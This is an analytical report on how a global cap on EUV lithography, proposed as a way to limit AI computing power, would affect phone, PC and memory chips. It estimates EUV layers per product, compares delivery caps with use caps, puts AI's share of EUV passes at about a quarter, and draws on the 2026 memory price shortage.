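# How a cap on EUV lithography would affect chips that are not for AI

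## What would an EUV cap limit, and which chips depend on EUV?

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. This is much shorter than the wavelengths older chipmaking machines use, so it can print finer patterns. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the EUV machines, called scanners. The first devices with EUV-printed chips came out in 2019. Chipmakers now use EUV for the processors in AI data centres and in recent phones and PCs, and for a growing share of ordinary computer memory.

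An EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes and ships in 40 containers, and only one firm sells them. That makes EUV easy to monitor, and some researchers who want to limit the world's AI computing power have suggested doing so through EUV. No worldwide cap appears to be in force. The closest measure is the Dutch ban on selling EUV scanners to China, which restricts who can buy the machines but not how many are sold worldwide. A worldwide cap would limit phone processors as well as AI chips, because the same scanners can print both equally well. How much it would affect phones, and whether an exemption could protect them, depends first on which products need EUV and how much of it they need.

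### How a fab prints a chip

A chip factory, or "fab", makes many chips at once on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across. A saw later cuts the wafer into individual chips, called dies. The fab builds up the circuits in layers and patterns each layer in much the same way. It coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it, and loads the wafer into a scanner with a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of one chip design. The scanner projects that pattern onto the resist. A developing fluid then washes away part of the resist, and the next machine can etch a trench, implant atoms or lay down metal in the bare areas. The fab strips off the remaining resist and starts again with the next mask. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, compares the process to developing a photograph dozens of times over.

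An EUV scanner exposes a wafer one small field at a time. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, describes the process in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview. The mask and wafer slide in opposite directions while the light sweeps over a field of 26 by 33 millimetres. The wafer then shifts and the scanner sweeps the next field, repeating this dozens of times until it has covered the wafer. Exposing a whole wafer to one mask is called an EUV pass. Passes are a convenient unit for measuring how much EUV a product uses, because a wafer with 20 EUV layers needs 20 passes.

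Patel's figure of 20 EUV layers is for N3, the "3-nanometre" process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. (A generation of manufacturing process is called a node; N5 came before N3.) An N3 wafer has about 70 lithography layers, and the other 50 or so are made with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, which use light at 193 or 248 nanometres. The layers divide this way because the transistors and the first levels of wiring above them are tiny and tightly packed, while the wires higher up, which carry power and signals over longer distances, are wide enough for DUV to print.

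Fabs would have little reason to use EUV for those wide layers even if scanners were plentiful, because EUV light is hard to produce and direct. A laser has to vaporise 50,000 droplets of tin every second to produce it. Air and glass absorb it, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. Each mirror absorbs roughly 40% of the light that reaches it, Larry Melvin of the design-software company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering. At that rate, six mirrors, the number he mentions, would leave less than 5% of the light. A blank EUV mask also costs about $100,000.

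Fabs can also use multi-patterning to print finer features with DUV than its wavelength suggests. They split one dense pattern into two or more coarser ones and print them in turn, with extra deposition and etching between. Chinese fabs, which cannot buy EUV scanners, make 7-nanometre chips this way. A single EUV pass replaces the whole sequence, so for some layers fabs use EUV only because it is cheaper and more convenient. They could make those layers with DUV if they had to, which matters a good deal for memory.

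### The products on the line

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's Rubin or Google's TPU. It needs memory as well as a processor. Patel estimates that equipping one gigawatt of data centre with Rubin chips requires about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 of DRAM, the working memory a processor uses as it runs.

The DRAM beside an accelerator's processor is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM dies with a very wide connection to the processor. Commodity DRAM is the ordinary kind used in phones, PCs and servers, under standard names such as DDR5 and LPDDR5. Advanced packaging joins processor dies and HBM stacks into one module; TSMC's version is called CoWoS. Patel considers packaging much simpler than making the chips. Its features are coarse enough to make without EUV, so a cap would affect it only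 by reducing the supply of dies to package.

Phone and PC processors are made on the same process nodes as AI accelerators. Harry Levinson, a lithography specialist, told Semiconductor Engineering that he expects EUV to be used for the chips with the most transistors, including mobile processors, AI accelerators and graphics chips. A cap on EUV would therefore not neatly separate AI logic chips from other logic chips.

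### How many EUV layers each product has

The published counts are harder to determine for memory. DRAM makers label their recent generations 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest. Micron uses Greek letters, so its 1γ (1-gamma) corresponds to the others' 1c.

Samsung was the first to use EUV in DRAM. The Elec reported that TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, had found a single EUV layer in the 1z memory of the Galaxy S21 phone. Samsung said its later 14-nanometre DDR5 had five, according to van Gerven in the trade magazine Bits&Chips. SK hynix started with one layer in 2021 and went to four at 1b, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix ramps 1c DRAM to 6 EUV layers*, which relays a Korean report. The figure for 1c is six in that article's headline, "five or more" in its text, and more than five in DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix expands EUV in 1c DRAM*.

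Samsung's current number of EUV layers is less certain. TrendForce also puts it at more than five for 1c, but Lee (2025), in a translated article from the Korean outlet Dealsite, wrote that Samsung had decided to use 30% fewer EUV layers than it had planned two or three years earlier, to improve its yield (the share of dies that work). Micron was the last to adopt EUV, starting with its 1γ generation. Lee reports that 1γ uses one EUV layer. AnandTech's *Micron to Bring EUV to Japan* had earlier reported that Micron intended to use EUV for several layers and would not say how many. The two reports can both be right, since the earlier one describes a plan.

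If Lee's count holds, Micron makes memory of the same generation as its rivals with perhaps a fifth of the EUV. DRAM makers therefore have some choice in how many EUV layers they use, and could use fewer if scanners became scarce. However, an industry source cited by TrendForce warns that the DUV route takes more steps and may lower yields over time. The industry is currently moving toward more EUV. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in early 2026 that DRAM makers were replacing DUV multi-patterning with single EUV exposures and would continue to do so (Tom's Hardware, *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*, 2026).

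Patel's figures for a gigawatt offer a rough cross-check. He puts the total at about 2 million EUV passes, of which the N3 wafers take 1.1 million. If each of the 6,000 wafers at 5 nanometres takes 10 to 20 passes, the 170,000 DRAM wafers get between four and a half and five passes each. This result is calculated from his figures and is sensitive to the rounding of the 2 million, but it agrees with the counts reported in the press for Samsung and SK hynix.

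| Product | EUV layers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| N3 logic: AI accelerators, recent phone and PC processors | about 20 of some 70 lithography layers | estimate by Patel |
| N5 logic | fewer than N3; no firm count | inference from Fouquet's remark that 3 nm is more "litho-intensive" than 4 nm, a close relative of N5 (Tom's Hardware) |
| Samsung DRAM | 1 at 1z; 5 at 14 nm; more than 5 reported for 1c | teardown (The Elec); Samsung's statement (van Gerven); press report (TrendForce) |
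| SK hynix DRAM | 1 at first; 4 at 1b; 5 or 6 at 1c | press reports (TweakTown, DIGITIMES) |
| Micron DRAM | none before 1γ; 1 reported at 1γ | press reports (AnandTech, Lee) |
| Flash memory (storage) | none | van Gerven; Semiconductor Engineering |
| Most car and power chips | none | inference from the short list of EUV users |

The DRAM rows cover ordinary memory as well as HBM. TechInsights has found EUV-printed dies in products anyone can buy. Its *SK hynix H5CGD8MHBD-X021 D1a EUV 24Gb DDR5 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* examines a die from a G.Skill memory module for desktop PCs, and its *Quick Look at SK hynix D1c DRAM Node* (2026) identifies the newest generation, 1c, in a DDR5 module of the compact type that laptops use.

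An EUV cap would not limit flash memory, which stores a phone's photos and apps, because its makers add capacity by stacking cells upwards instead of shrinking them. The evidence for car and power chips is indirect. Semiconductor Engineering counts five companies that run EUV in high-volume production (TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK hynix and Micron), with Japan's Rapidus planning to join them in 2027, so a chip from any other manufacturer contains no EUV layers. The table uses "most" because VerWey lists autonomous driving systems among the products that depend on EUV. Although the table shows zero for flash memory, a cap could still affect phones, which also need a processor and DRAM.

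### Capping deliveries and capping use

An EUV cap can mean either a delivery cap, which limits how many new scanners ASML ships in a year, or a use cap, which limits how many EUV passes the scanners already in fabs may make. Either could include a carve-out, which is an exemption for specified products, scanners, fabs or firms. A use cap would take effect much faster because it applies to all the scanners already installed, while a delivery cap affects only the new ones added each year.

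In March 2026, Patel estimated that there were 250 to 300 EUV scanners. This is one analyst's rough figure, given in conversation, and it counts slow early machines together with recent ones that he says are more than twice as capable. Annual shipments are better documented. ASML shipped 44 EUV scanners in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. RTÉ's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI demand boosts new orders* (2026) reported in April that ASML expected to ship 60 that year and have capacity for 80 in 2027. By July, ASML (2026) had raised its 2026 forecast to about 65, with 30% more capacity to follow in 2027 and a further 30% under study for 2028. Those increases would bring capacity to about 85 machines and then 110. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) also gives 110 for 2028 and reports that ASML is looking for perhaps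 a dozen more. In March, Patel had expected ASML to reach only a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade.

These plans are for "low-NA" scanners, the standard type. A newer "high-NA" type prints finer lines because its optics accept light over a wider angle. ASML has delivered only a handful of high-NA scanners, but Intel uses them to make some products already on sale. Whoever sets a cap would have to decide whether these scanners count toward it.

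The next table compares Patel's estimate of the stock of EUV scanners with ASML's plans and adds two hypothetical caps that start in January 2027. One holds deliveries at their 2025 level of 48 a year, and the other stops them. The columns to the right of the second are calculations that treat Patel's range as the stock at the start of 2026 and assume that no scanner retires.

| Year | Scanners shipped or planned | Stock at year's end, no cap | Stock if deliveries stay at 48 | Stock if deliveries stop |
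|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about 65 | 315–365 | 315–365 | 315–365 |
| 2027 | about 85 | 400–450 | 365–415 | 315–365 |
| 2028 | about 110 | 510–560 | 410–460 | 315–365 |

The freeze at 48 leaves the world with 8 or 9% fewer scanners after one year than it would otherwise have had, and just under a fifth fewer after two. The complete stop takes a year to produce a gap of about a fifth. Scanners already in fabs keep working in both cases, so a delivery cap limits growth without reducing existing output. A use cap that cut passes by a fifth would immediately reduce the output of chips already in production.

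The delay could be longer than the table implies. Chipmakers order equipment 18 months to two years before they receive it, according to The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026), so the scanners arriving in late 2026 were mostly ordered around 2025. By July ASML had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and a large number for 2028. A cap that spared existing orders could hardly reduce deliveries before 2028, and then only of scanners not yet sold. A cap that overrode those orders could reduce deliveries sooner, but the effect on chip output would still lag, because ASML ships each scanner in pieces and rebuilding and testing it at the fab takes many more months. The shortage would first affect fabs that are not yet running, such as the one Samsung plans to open in Yongin, South Korea, in 2029. Prices might react sooner than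 output if chip buyers expected a shortage and tried to secure supplies early, but how strongly they would do so is unknown.

The evidence on whether a delivery cap would bind changed in October, when ASML (2026) said in its third-quarter results that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. Chipmakers as a group want more scanners than they can get, though TSMC said in July that it did not expect equipment to hold back its own expansion. So a legal limit below ASML's planned supply, about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, would take away scanners that chipmakers wanted. A higher limit would have no effect until ASML had built more capacity, and the first phase of its new site in Eindhoven is not due before 2029.

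If a cap fixed the number of machines delivered, the world's EUV capacity would still creep up. ASML sells upgrades that let installed scanners process more wafers, and demand for them is strong. Many are software upgrades that take little machine time to install. New models are also faster than old ones. ASML would have a strong incentive to increase capacity in both ways. Lawmakers could cap wafer capacity instead of machines, but the rule would be more complicated.

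A use cap closes that gap because it counts the passes themselves, but it is much harder to enforce. Enforcing a delivery cap would take little more than ASML's shipping records, while a use cap would require metering several hundred scanners inside the fabs of five competing companies. If each scanner processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, as Patel assumes, it makes about 590,000 passes a year (arithmetic). That is enough for nearly 30,000 N3 wafers or about 118,000 DRAM wafers with five EUV layers, and both would count against the same allowance under a use cap.

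## How much EUV capacity goes to AI chips?

AI chips probably use about a quarter of the world's EUV passes in 2026. This estimate has a wide margin of error because neither ASML nor any chipmaker appears to have published a count of passes by product. Estimating the share requires working out how many wafers AI chips need, converting those wafers into passes, and comparing the total with the number of passes the world's scanners can make.

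Two of the most detailed estimates of AI's share of wafers are compatible, but they differ widely because they measure different things. One puts AI at about 11% of the most advanced logic wafers, and the other puts it at just under 60%.

### Two estimates of AI's wafers

The lower figure comes from *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its data covers the accelerators of four US designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. In 2024 and 2025 these accelerators used about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers, but a far larger share of the other main components. They used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and still 80 to 85% after TSMC expanded it. Their share of HBM, measured by value, rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's methodology.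 Packaging needs no EUV, so only the logic and memory figures are directly relevant to a cap.

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), from Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, gives the higher figure. It forecasts that AI will use just under 60% of TSMC's N3 wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Phones and PCs accounted for most N3 demand from the node's start in 2023, but that changes in 2026 because Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 are all made on N3. SemiAnalysis sells the models behind these forecasts, so outsiders can compare the results with other estimates but cannot easily check every step.

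| | Epoch AI | Chiam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2024 and 2025 | 2026 and 2027 |
| Wafers in the total | N3 and N5 families, worldwide | TSMC's N3 family only |
| AI chips counted | accelerators of four designers | accelerators, host processors and network chips |
| AI's share | about 11% | just under 60%, then 86% |

AI's calculated share of EUV capacity depends most on which nodes are counted in the total. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2025 add up to about 2.4 million N5 wafers worldwide and 1.4 million N3 wafers, so leaving N5 out of the total greatly raises AI's share once AI chips have moved to N3.

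The years matter because that move had barely begun in 2025. Nvidia's main product then was Blackwell, which is made on a process in the N5 family, and Patel says Apple used the vast majority of N3. Epoch AI also thinks Apple probably used more N3 wafers than all four AI designers together.

The last difference is what counts as an AI chip. Chiam and colleagues include an AI server's host processors, which run the machine and feed work to the accelerators, and its network chips, which connect accelerators to one another. Epoch AI leaves out both, along with accelerators from smaller designers such as Meta and Microsoft.

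A rough calculation makes the newer estimate comparable with the older one. TSMC made 385,000 to 400,000 N3 wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, it would make about 1.5 to 1.6 million in 2026, a little over 900,000 of them for AI chips. World output of N3 and N5 together, also at the late-2025 rate, is about 4.3 million wafers a year, so AI's N3 wafers alone would be just over a fifth of the total.

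AI chips on N5 would add to that, since Chiam and colleagues expect Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026. If these N5 chips took another 400,000 wafers, roughly what all four designers used in 2025, AI's share would reach about 30%. So the 60% for N3 corresponds to perhaps 20 to 30% of leading-edge logic as Epoch AI defines it. That is two or three times the 2025 share, though part of the increase comes from the wider definition of an AI chip.

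The rest is growth, for which there is other evidence. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* reports that TSMC expects demand for AI accelerator wafers to be 11 times as high in 2026 as in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that Google's TPU shipments through Broadcom, its design partner, rose by about 65% in a single quarter of 2026. An estimate for 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how much EUV capacity AI uses now.

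### How Epoch AI gets from revenue to wafers

TSMC reports its revenue from each node but not the number of wafers it makes, so Epoch AI estimates that number by dividing the revenue by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned about $8.0 billion from N3, which comes to 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's wafers at these nodes, so the worldwide total is about 445,000.

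Epoch AI's price range for an N3 wafer is $17,000 to $22,000. That uncertainty alone would put TSMC's output for the quarter between about 365,000 and 470,000 wafers. TSMC's share of the world total is also uncertain and could be 85% or 95%.

Epoch AI's figures for TSMC's N3 wafers are 4 to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's own count in every quarter of 2025. Epoch AI suggests the reason may be that it uses a fixed price per wafer, while TSMC's revenue per wafer varies with the customer and the version of N3. A gap of that size is small for estimating EUV use.

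To estimate how many of those wafers went to AI, Epoch AI first uses the designers' sales to estimate how many chips of each type they sold. It then adds chips that the designers had made but not sold, since these also used wafers and EUV passes. The unsold chips include 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that Nvidia could not sell after the US tightened its export rules in April 2025.

The next step is to divide the number of chips by the number of working chips each wafer yields. That depends on the size of the die and the share of dies that work, which is typically between 50% and 85% at these nodes. A chip with a 50% yield needs 1.7 times as many wafers as the same chip with an 85% yield. To account for such uncertainties, Epoch AI runs its calculation 10,000 times with different values drawn from each range. It is more confident in its annual totals than in its quarterly ones, which are sensitive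 to assumptions about when each chip was in the fab.

Timing also seems to explain why Epoch AI has published different shares for the same year. Its announcement gives about 11% for both 2024 and 2025, while its methodology gives 7.1% for 2024 and about 10% for 2025. Another Epoch AI page gives about 12% for 2025. The methodology assigns $7.0 billion of logic manufacturing in 2025 to AI chips. At the wafer prices it uses, that buys 370,000 to 400,000 wafers, or about 10% of the 3.8 million the world made that year.

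The page with the higher figure uses a lag of 16 weeks between making the logic dies and shipping the finished chip, instead of the methodology's ten. It therefore compares AI's wafers with world output from an earlier twelve months, which was only 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. The same 370,000 to 400,000 wafers would be 11 or 12% of that total. Either way, roughly nine in ten leading-edge logic wafers in 2025 went to something other than the four designers' accelerators.

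### How many passes a gigawatt of AI chips needs

Patel's figures for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips make it possible to convert AI's wafers into EUV passes:

| Wafers for one gigawatt | EUV passes per wafer | Total passes |
|---|---|---|
| 55,000 of N3 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 6,000 of N5 | 10 to 20 (assumed) | 0.06 to 0.12 million |
| 170,000 of DRAM | 4.6 to 4.9 (implied) | about 0.8 million |
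| All wafers | | about 2 million |

Each scanner makes about 590,000 passes a year, so producing one gigawatt of these chips a year takes 3.4 scanners, close to the 3.5 that Patel gives.

The DRAM row is the least certain, because it is what remains after subtracting the other rows from a rounded total. A true total of 1.9 million passes would mean about four EUV layers per DRAM wafer, and 2.1 million would mean a little over five, which still fits the press counts. In 2022, ASML gave a figure of about five for DRAM, according to SemiWiki's account of a conference presentation. ASML also told SemiWiki that DRAM has about eight critical layers and that EUV use could eventually reach ten exposures per wafer.

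Micron's memory, which reportedly has one EUV layer, would lower the average. The total would fall to about 1.4 million passes if every DRAM wafer in the gigawatt had one EUV layer, and rise to about 2.2 million if every wafer had six. The choice of memory supplier can therefore change an AI system's EUV use by more than a third, even if its processors stay the same.

The count of N3 wafers is harder to check independently. Chiam and colleagues calculate that about 109,000 N3 wafers, a quarter of those they expect smartphones to use in 2026, could make 700,000 Rubins. At that rate, Patel's 55,000 wafers would make about 350,000 Rubins, and the gigawatt would give each just under 3 kilowatts. This has to cover the accelerator and its share of the host processors, networking and cooling. Epoch AI gives about 1 kilowatt for a single AI chip, so 3 kilowatts is believable for a larger chip and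 its share of the other equipment. However, both wafer figures come from SemiAnalysis, so they could share the same mistake.

Using Rubin to represent all AI chips is a further simplification. The same 109,000 wafers would make about 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7, and their total in gigawatts depends on how much power each TPU draws. N3 also comes in several versions. Chiam and colleagues note that N3E, which Google's TPUs use, has far fewer EUV layers than the original. Adding or removing one EUV layer on N3 wafers changes the total for a gigawatt by 55,000 passes, or nearly 3%.

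### AI's share of all passes

The 250 to 300 scanners that Patel counted in early 2026 could make 148 to 177 million passes a year at his rate. The 315 to 365 expected by the start of 2027 could make 186 to 216 million. The next table shows AI's passes as a share of these totals. It assumes the number of scanners is fixed during each year, which is a reasonable simplification because a new scanner takes many months to start production.

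| AI chips made in a year | Passes they need | Share of all passes, 2026 | Share of all passes, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigawatts | 20 million | 11–14% | 9–11% |
| 20 gigawatts | 40 million | 23–27% | 19–21% |
| 30 gigawatts | 60 million | 34–41% | 28–32% |
| 40 gigawatts | 80 million | 45–54% | 37–43% |

For 2026, 20 gigawatts is a sensible central case. Patel expects data centres in the United States alone to add about that much capacity during the year, although chipmakers will have printed some of the chips for it in 2025. The N3 figures also support this estimate. A little over 900,000 wafers, at 55,000 a gigawatt, are enough for about 17 gigawatts, and Blackwell and other N5 chips would add several more. TSMC may also make more N3 wafers than this, since Chiam and colleagues expect it to run the node at over 100% of its rated capacity in the second half of the year.

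According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, all the AI chips in its sales data would together draw just over 10 gigawatts. That figure counts only the chips' own power, while Patel's includes the rest of the data centre, so the two are not directly comparable. Even so, a single year's production is now large compared with everything the industry had sold before.

At 20 gigawatts, AI would use about a quarter of the world's EUV passes. This is much less than AI's share of N3, because the total also includes passes for ordinary memory and N5 wafers, most of which go to other uses. Phone makers are also moving to TSMC's 2-nanometre node, which Patel says can make only mobile chips for now.

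AI's share of DRAM can be estimated from another SemiAnalysis calculation, in which Chiam and colleagues give an amount of memory equal to about 7% of all DRAM demand in 2026 and nearly 80% of HBM demand. HBM must then be about 9% of all DRAM bits. Because HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit, it would use between 22 and 28% of DRAM wafers. AI servers also need ordinary DRAM: each host processor in a Rubin system has 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as in the previous generation.

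The range is wider for 2027. If TSMC made no more N3 wafers than in 2026, AI's 86% share of them would still be enough for about 25 gigawatts. TSMC is adding N3 capacity, so 30 gigawatts is possible even as AI production on N5 winds down. At 25 to 30 gigawatts, AI chips would use between just under a quarter and about a third of all EUV passes.

### How far off the estimate could be

Scanner speed is the biggest uncertainty. Patel's 75 wafers an hour is well below what ASML advertises. Maas (2022), in *Industrialization of EUVL and Future Roadmap*, lists rated speeds from 112 wafers an hour for an early production model to 220 for the NXE:3800E, a recent one. ASML measures these speeds at a fixed dose of light, which SemiWiki gives as 30 millijoules per square centimetre, and layers that need a higher dose take longer to expose. Fabs also lose time between batches. But if the world's scanners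 averaged 120 wafers an hour, they could make 60% more passes than Patel assumes, and 20 gigawatts of AI chips would use only 14 to 17% of those passes.

The one public total of EUV exposures points to a lower rate. SemiWiki reports that ASML had shipped 136 EUV scanners by early 2022, and that they had exposed about 70 million wafers in total. That is about 515,000 wafers per scanner since it began working, less than Patel's figure for a single year. This shows that scanners have spent long periods making far fewer passes than their rated speed allows, but not that 75 an hour is too high for 2026, because many of the scanners were new at the time and the early models were slow.

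Some EUV scanners may still be making fewer passes than Patel's rate implies. Patel says memory makers are short of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where the machines stand, and will not have significant new ones until late 2027 or 2028. Fabs also use scanners to develop new processes, and those passes produce nothing for sale. If the world's scanners make fewer passes in total than Patel's rate implies, AI's share is higher than a quarter.

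AI's 40 million passes would be just over half of the world's total at most. At late-2025 rates, the world's N3 and N5 wafers alone need 61 to 87 million passes a year, depending on how many layers N5 has, and the memory in 20 gigawatts of AI systems adds about 16 million. AI's true share must be lower, because these figures leave out the memory printed with EUV in phones, PCs and ordinary servers. The plausible range for 2026 is therefore about 15 to 50%. A quarter is the best single guess, but a third would not be surprising.

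ASML's published figures cannot narrow that range much. The company reports exposures by type of machine. Its high-NA scanners, for example, have exposed more than 1.35 million wafers in total, according to TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026). ASML also reports sales by type of customer. Logic makers accounted for 66% of system sales and memory makers for 34% in results that Tom's Hardware reported early in 2026. By the second quarter the split was 51% to 49%, according to ASML's earnings call, transcribed in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. These percentages include DUV machines and measure the value of sales, not capacity. They also cannot separate AI chips from phone chips, because TSMC counts as a logic customer whichever it makes.

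AI's share of new capacity may be larger than its share of existing capacity. The 65 or so scanners that ASML planned to ship in 2026 can make about 38 million passes a year. If AI production rose from 20 gigawatts in 2026 to 30 in 2027, it would need another 20 million passes a year, over half of what those scanners add. A rise to 25 gigawatts would need about a quarter of what they add. A delivery cap withholds only new capacity, so in the faster case, the share of lost passes that AI would have used is about twice as large under a delivery cap as under an across-the-board use cap.

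## What does the shortage of 2026 show about phones, PCs and memory?

In 2026 the world ran short of advanced chips while AI companies kept buying more of them, which is roughly the situation an EUV cap would create. But this shortage arose because memory makers had run out of cleanroom space for new machines and were moving DRAM wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, not because they lacked EUV scanners. Patel said in March that scanners would become the main constraint only later in the decade. The shortage is therefore good evidence of who goes without when chips are scarce, but weaker evidence of how many chips a cap would remove.

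### A shortage of buildings

Patel traces the shortage to 2023, when memory makers were losing money and decided not to build new fabs. Prices did not recover strongly until 2025. The makers then took three to six months to start building, and a fab takes about two years to finish. TSMC has a similar problem with N3. Chiam and colleagues write that the company has to build more fab space before it can install more machines, and they expected it to fall short of demand for two years.

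An EUV cap of similar size might limit memory output less than a lack of cleanroom space does. A company with no free cleanroom space cannot add much output by any method, but one with a new fab and too few EUV scanners could still print more of its layers with DUV, as Micron reportedly does. N3 processors have too many EUV layers for that to be practical.

Flash memory, which needs no EUV, also became more expensive in 2026. Average DRAM prices rose 47% in the second quarter and flash prices 63%, according to the market-research firm IDC, as reported in Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). Some of the harm to the phone and PC markets therefore came from a component that an EUV cap would not limit.

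New fabs should eventually end the shortage, and IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028. A delivery cap that exempted existing orders would start to reduce scanner deliveries at about the same time. The new fabs would then have too few scanners, and the shortage could last longer.

### How far DRAM prices rose

Large buyers pay contract prices, which they negotiate with the memory makers. The estimates of how fast these rose in 2026 disagree:

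| Quarter | Rise over the previous quarter | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4Q 2025 | 45–50% (TrendForce) | |
| 1Q 2026 | 90–95% (TrendForce forecast) | |
| 2Q 2026 | 47% (IDC) | about 80% |
| 3Q 2026 | low double digits (IDC) | about 40% |
| 4Q 2026 | 10–15% (TrendForce forecast) | about 20% |

The first two rows come from Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). In January, the forecast for early 2026 had been only 55–60%, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026). The right-hand column comes from reports that TrendForce relayed in October, in IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*.

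The rises in the middle column, multiplied together, make DRAM 4.6 to 5 times as expensive in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. IDC research director Nabila Popal gave a similar figure, saying memory costs had risen about 350%, to 4.5 times their earlier level, according to IT-Online's *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come* (2026). With the higher estimates for the second and third quarters, DRAM would be about seven times as expensive.

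Revenue fits the lower figure better. The DRAM industry took in $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $192.6 billion a year later, about 4.7 times as much. The later figure is TrendForce's, from 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. For all DRAM to have become seven times as expensive, makers would have had to ship about a third less of it. But prices for HBM and under long contracts move less, so the price of ordinary DRAM outside those contracts may have risen by more than 4.5 times.

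Most of the extra DRAM revenue came from higher prices. DRAM wafer capacity was still growing, as Chiam and colleagues note, but demand grew faster. A cap on EUV deliveries would also slow capacity growth, and the 2026 figures show that prices can multiply when capacity grows more slowly than demand.

HBM was only one cause of the shortage. 聯合新聞網 reports that prices rose in the third quarter mainly because North American cloud companies ordered more RDIMMs, the modules of ordinary DRAM that servers use. Chiam and colleagues noted in March that ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable as HBM, so memory makers had less reason to move more wafers to HBM. Phone makers were therefore competing with server owners for ordinary DRAM, as well as losing supply to HBM.

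Prices were rising more slowly by the end of the year. Nearly half of DRAM purchases were under long contracts with price ceilings, and PC and phone makers were close to the most they could pay.

### What happened to phones and PCs

Smartphone shipments fell 22% in the third quarter of 2026, to 255.3 million, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Counterpoint, another research firm, estimated that they fell 20%, to the lowest third-quarter level since 2012, as reported in The Indian Express' *Global smartphone shipments record worst third quarter in 14 years*.

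IDC published new annual estimates on 2 December. The 2026 column below includes a forecast for the last weeks of the year, and the 2025 figures marked "about" are calculated from IDC's percentages.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion (−14%) | 953 million (−12.6%) |
| Average phone price | about $455 | $586 (+28.7%) | $682 (+16.5%) |
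| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 255 million (−13.9%) | 227 million (−11.2%) |

PC prices also rose. IDC expects the average PC to cost 34.8% more in the last quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and the average price for 2027 to be 15.7% higher than for 2026.

These averages overstate how much more a buyer pays for the same device, because the average rises when the cheapest phones disappear from the shops, even if no maker changes a price. According to Tom's Guide's *Global smartphone shipments plunge a record 22%*, Apple raised the prices of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max by $100 each, or about 10% on a $1,000 phone. Even so, IDC's figures imply that the world spent about 11% more on phones in 2026 than in 2025 and got 14% fewer.

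PC brands also reduced the storage in their mainstream models to save money, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*, which relays a TrendForce report from September. According to the same report, suppliers were winding down GDDR6, the graphics DRAM in the PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series consoles, and could make only limited amounts of the newer GDDR7 because server memory had priority for advanced capacity. Console makers therefore faced the same kind of pressure as phone makers.

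Factors other than memory also contributed to the decline in phone shipments. Apple moved the launch of its basic iPhone 18 from late 2026 to early 2027. In December 2025 IDC expected this to cut iPhone shipments by 4.2% in 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Component shortage, product delays to dent smartphone industry growth in 2026*. That is about 10 million phones, less than 1% of the market. IDC also mentions more expensive processors and capacitors and a weaker economy, but still treats memory as the main cause, according to IT之家's *IDC 预计：智能手机、个人电脑出货将连续 2 年出现双位数百分比下滑*.

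Higher DRAM prices took time to reach phone buyers. Contract prices rose by almost half in the last quarter of 2025, but the record fall in phone shipments came three quarters later. Phone makers first used up cheaper stock, and some had contracts at older prices. Patel says Apple's contracts usually last three months to a year. A cap's effects on consumers would probably lag behind chip prices in the same way.

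IT-Online reports that some phone makers raised production in late 2026, despite slow sales, because they expected components to be scarcer in 2027. PC makers kept buying DRAM for the same reason. An announced cap could prompt similar stockpiling and raise memory prices well before it restricted the supply of EUV scanners.

### The forecasts and the outcome

| When made | Forecaster | Change in phone shipments, 2026 |
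|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | IDC | −0.9% |
| March 2026 | Chiam and colleagues | −10 to −15% (all consumer devices) |
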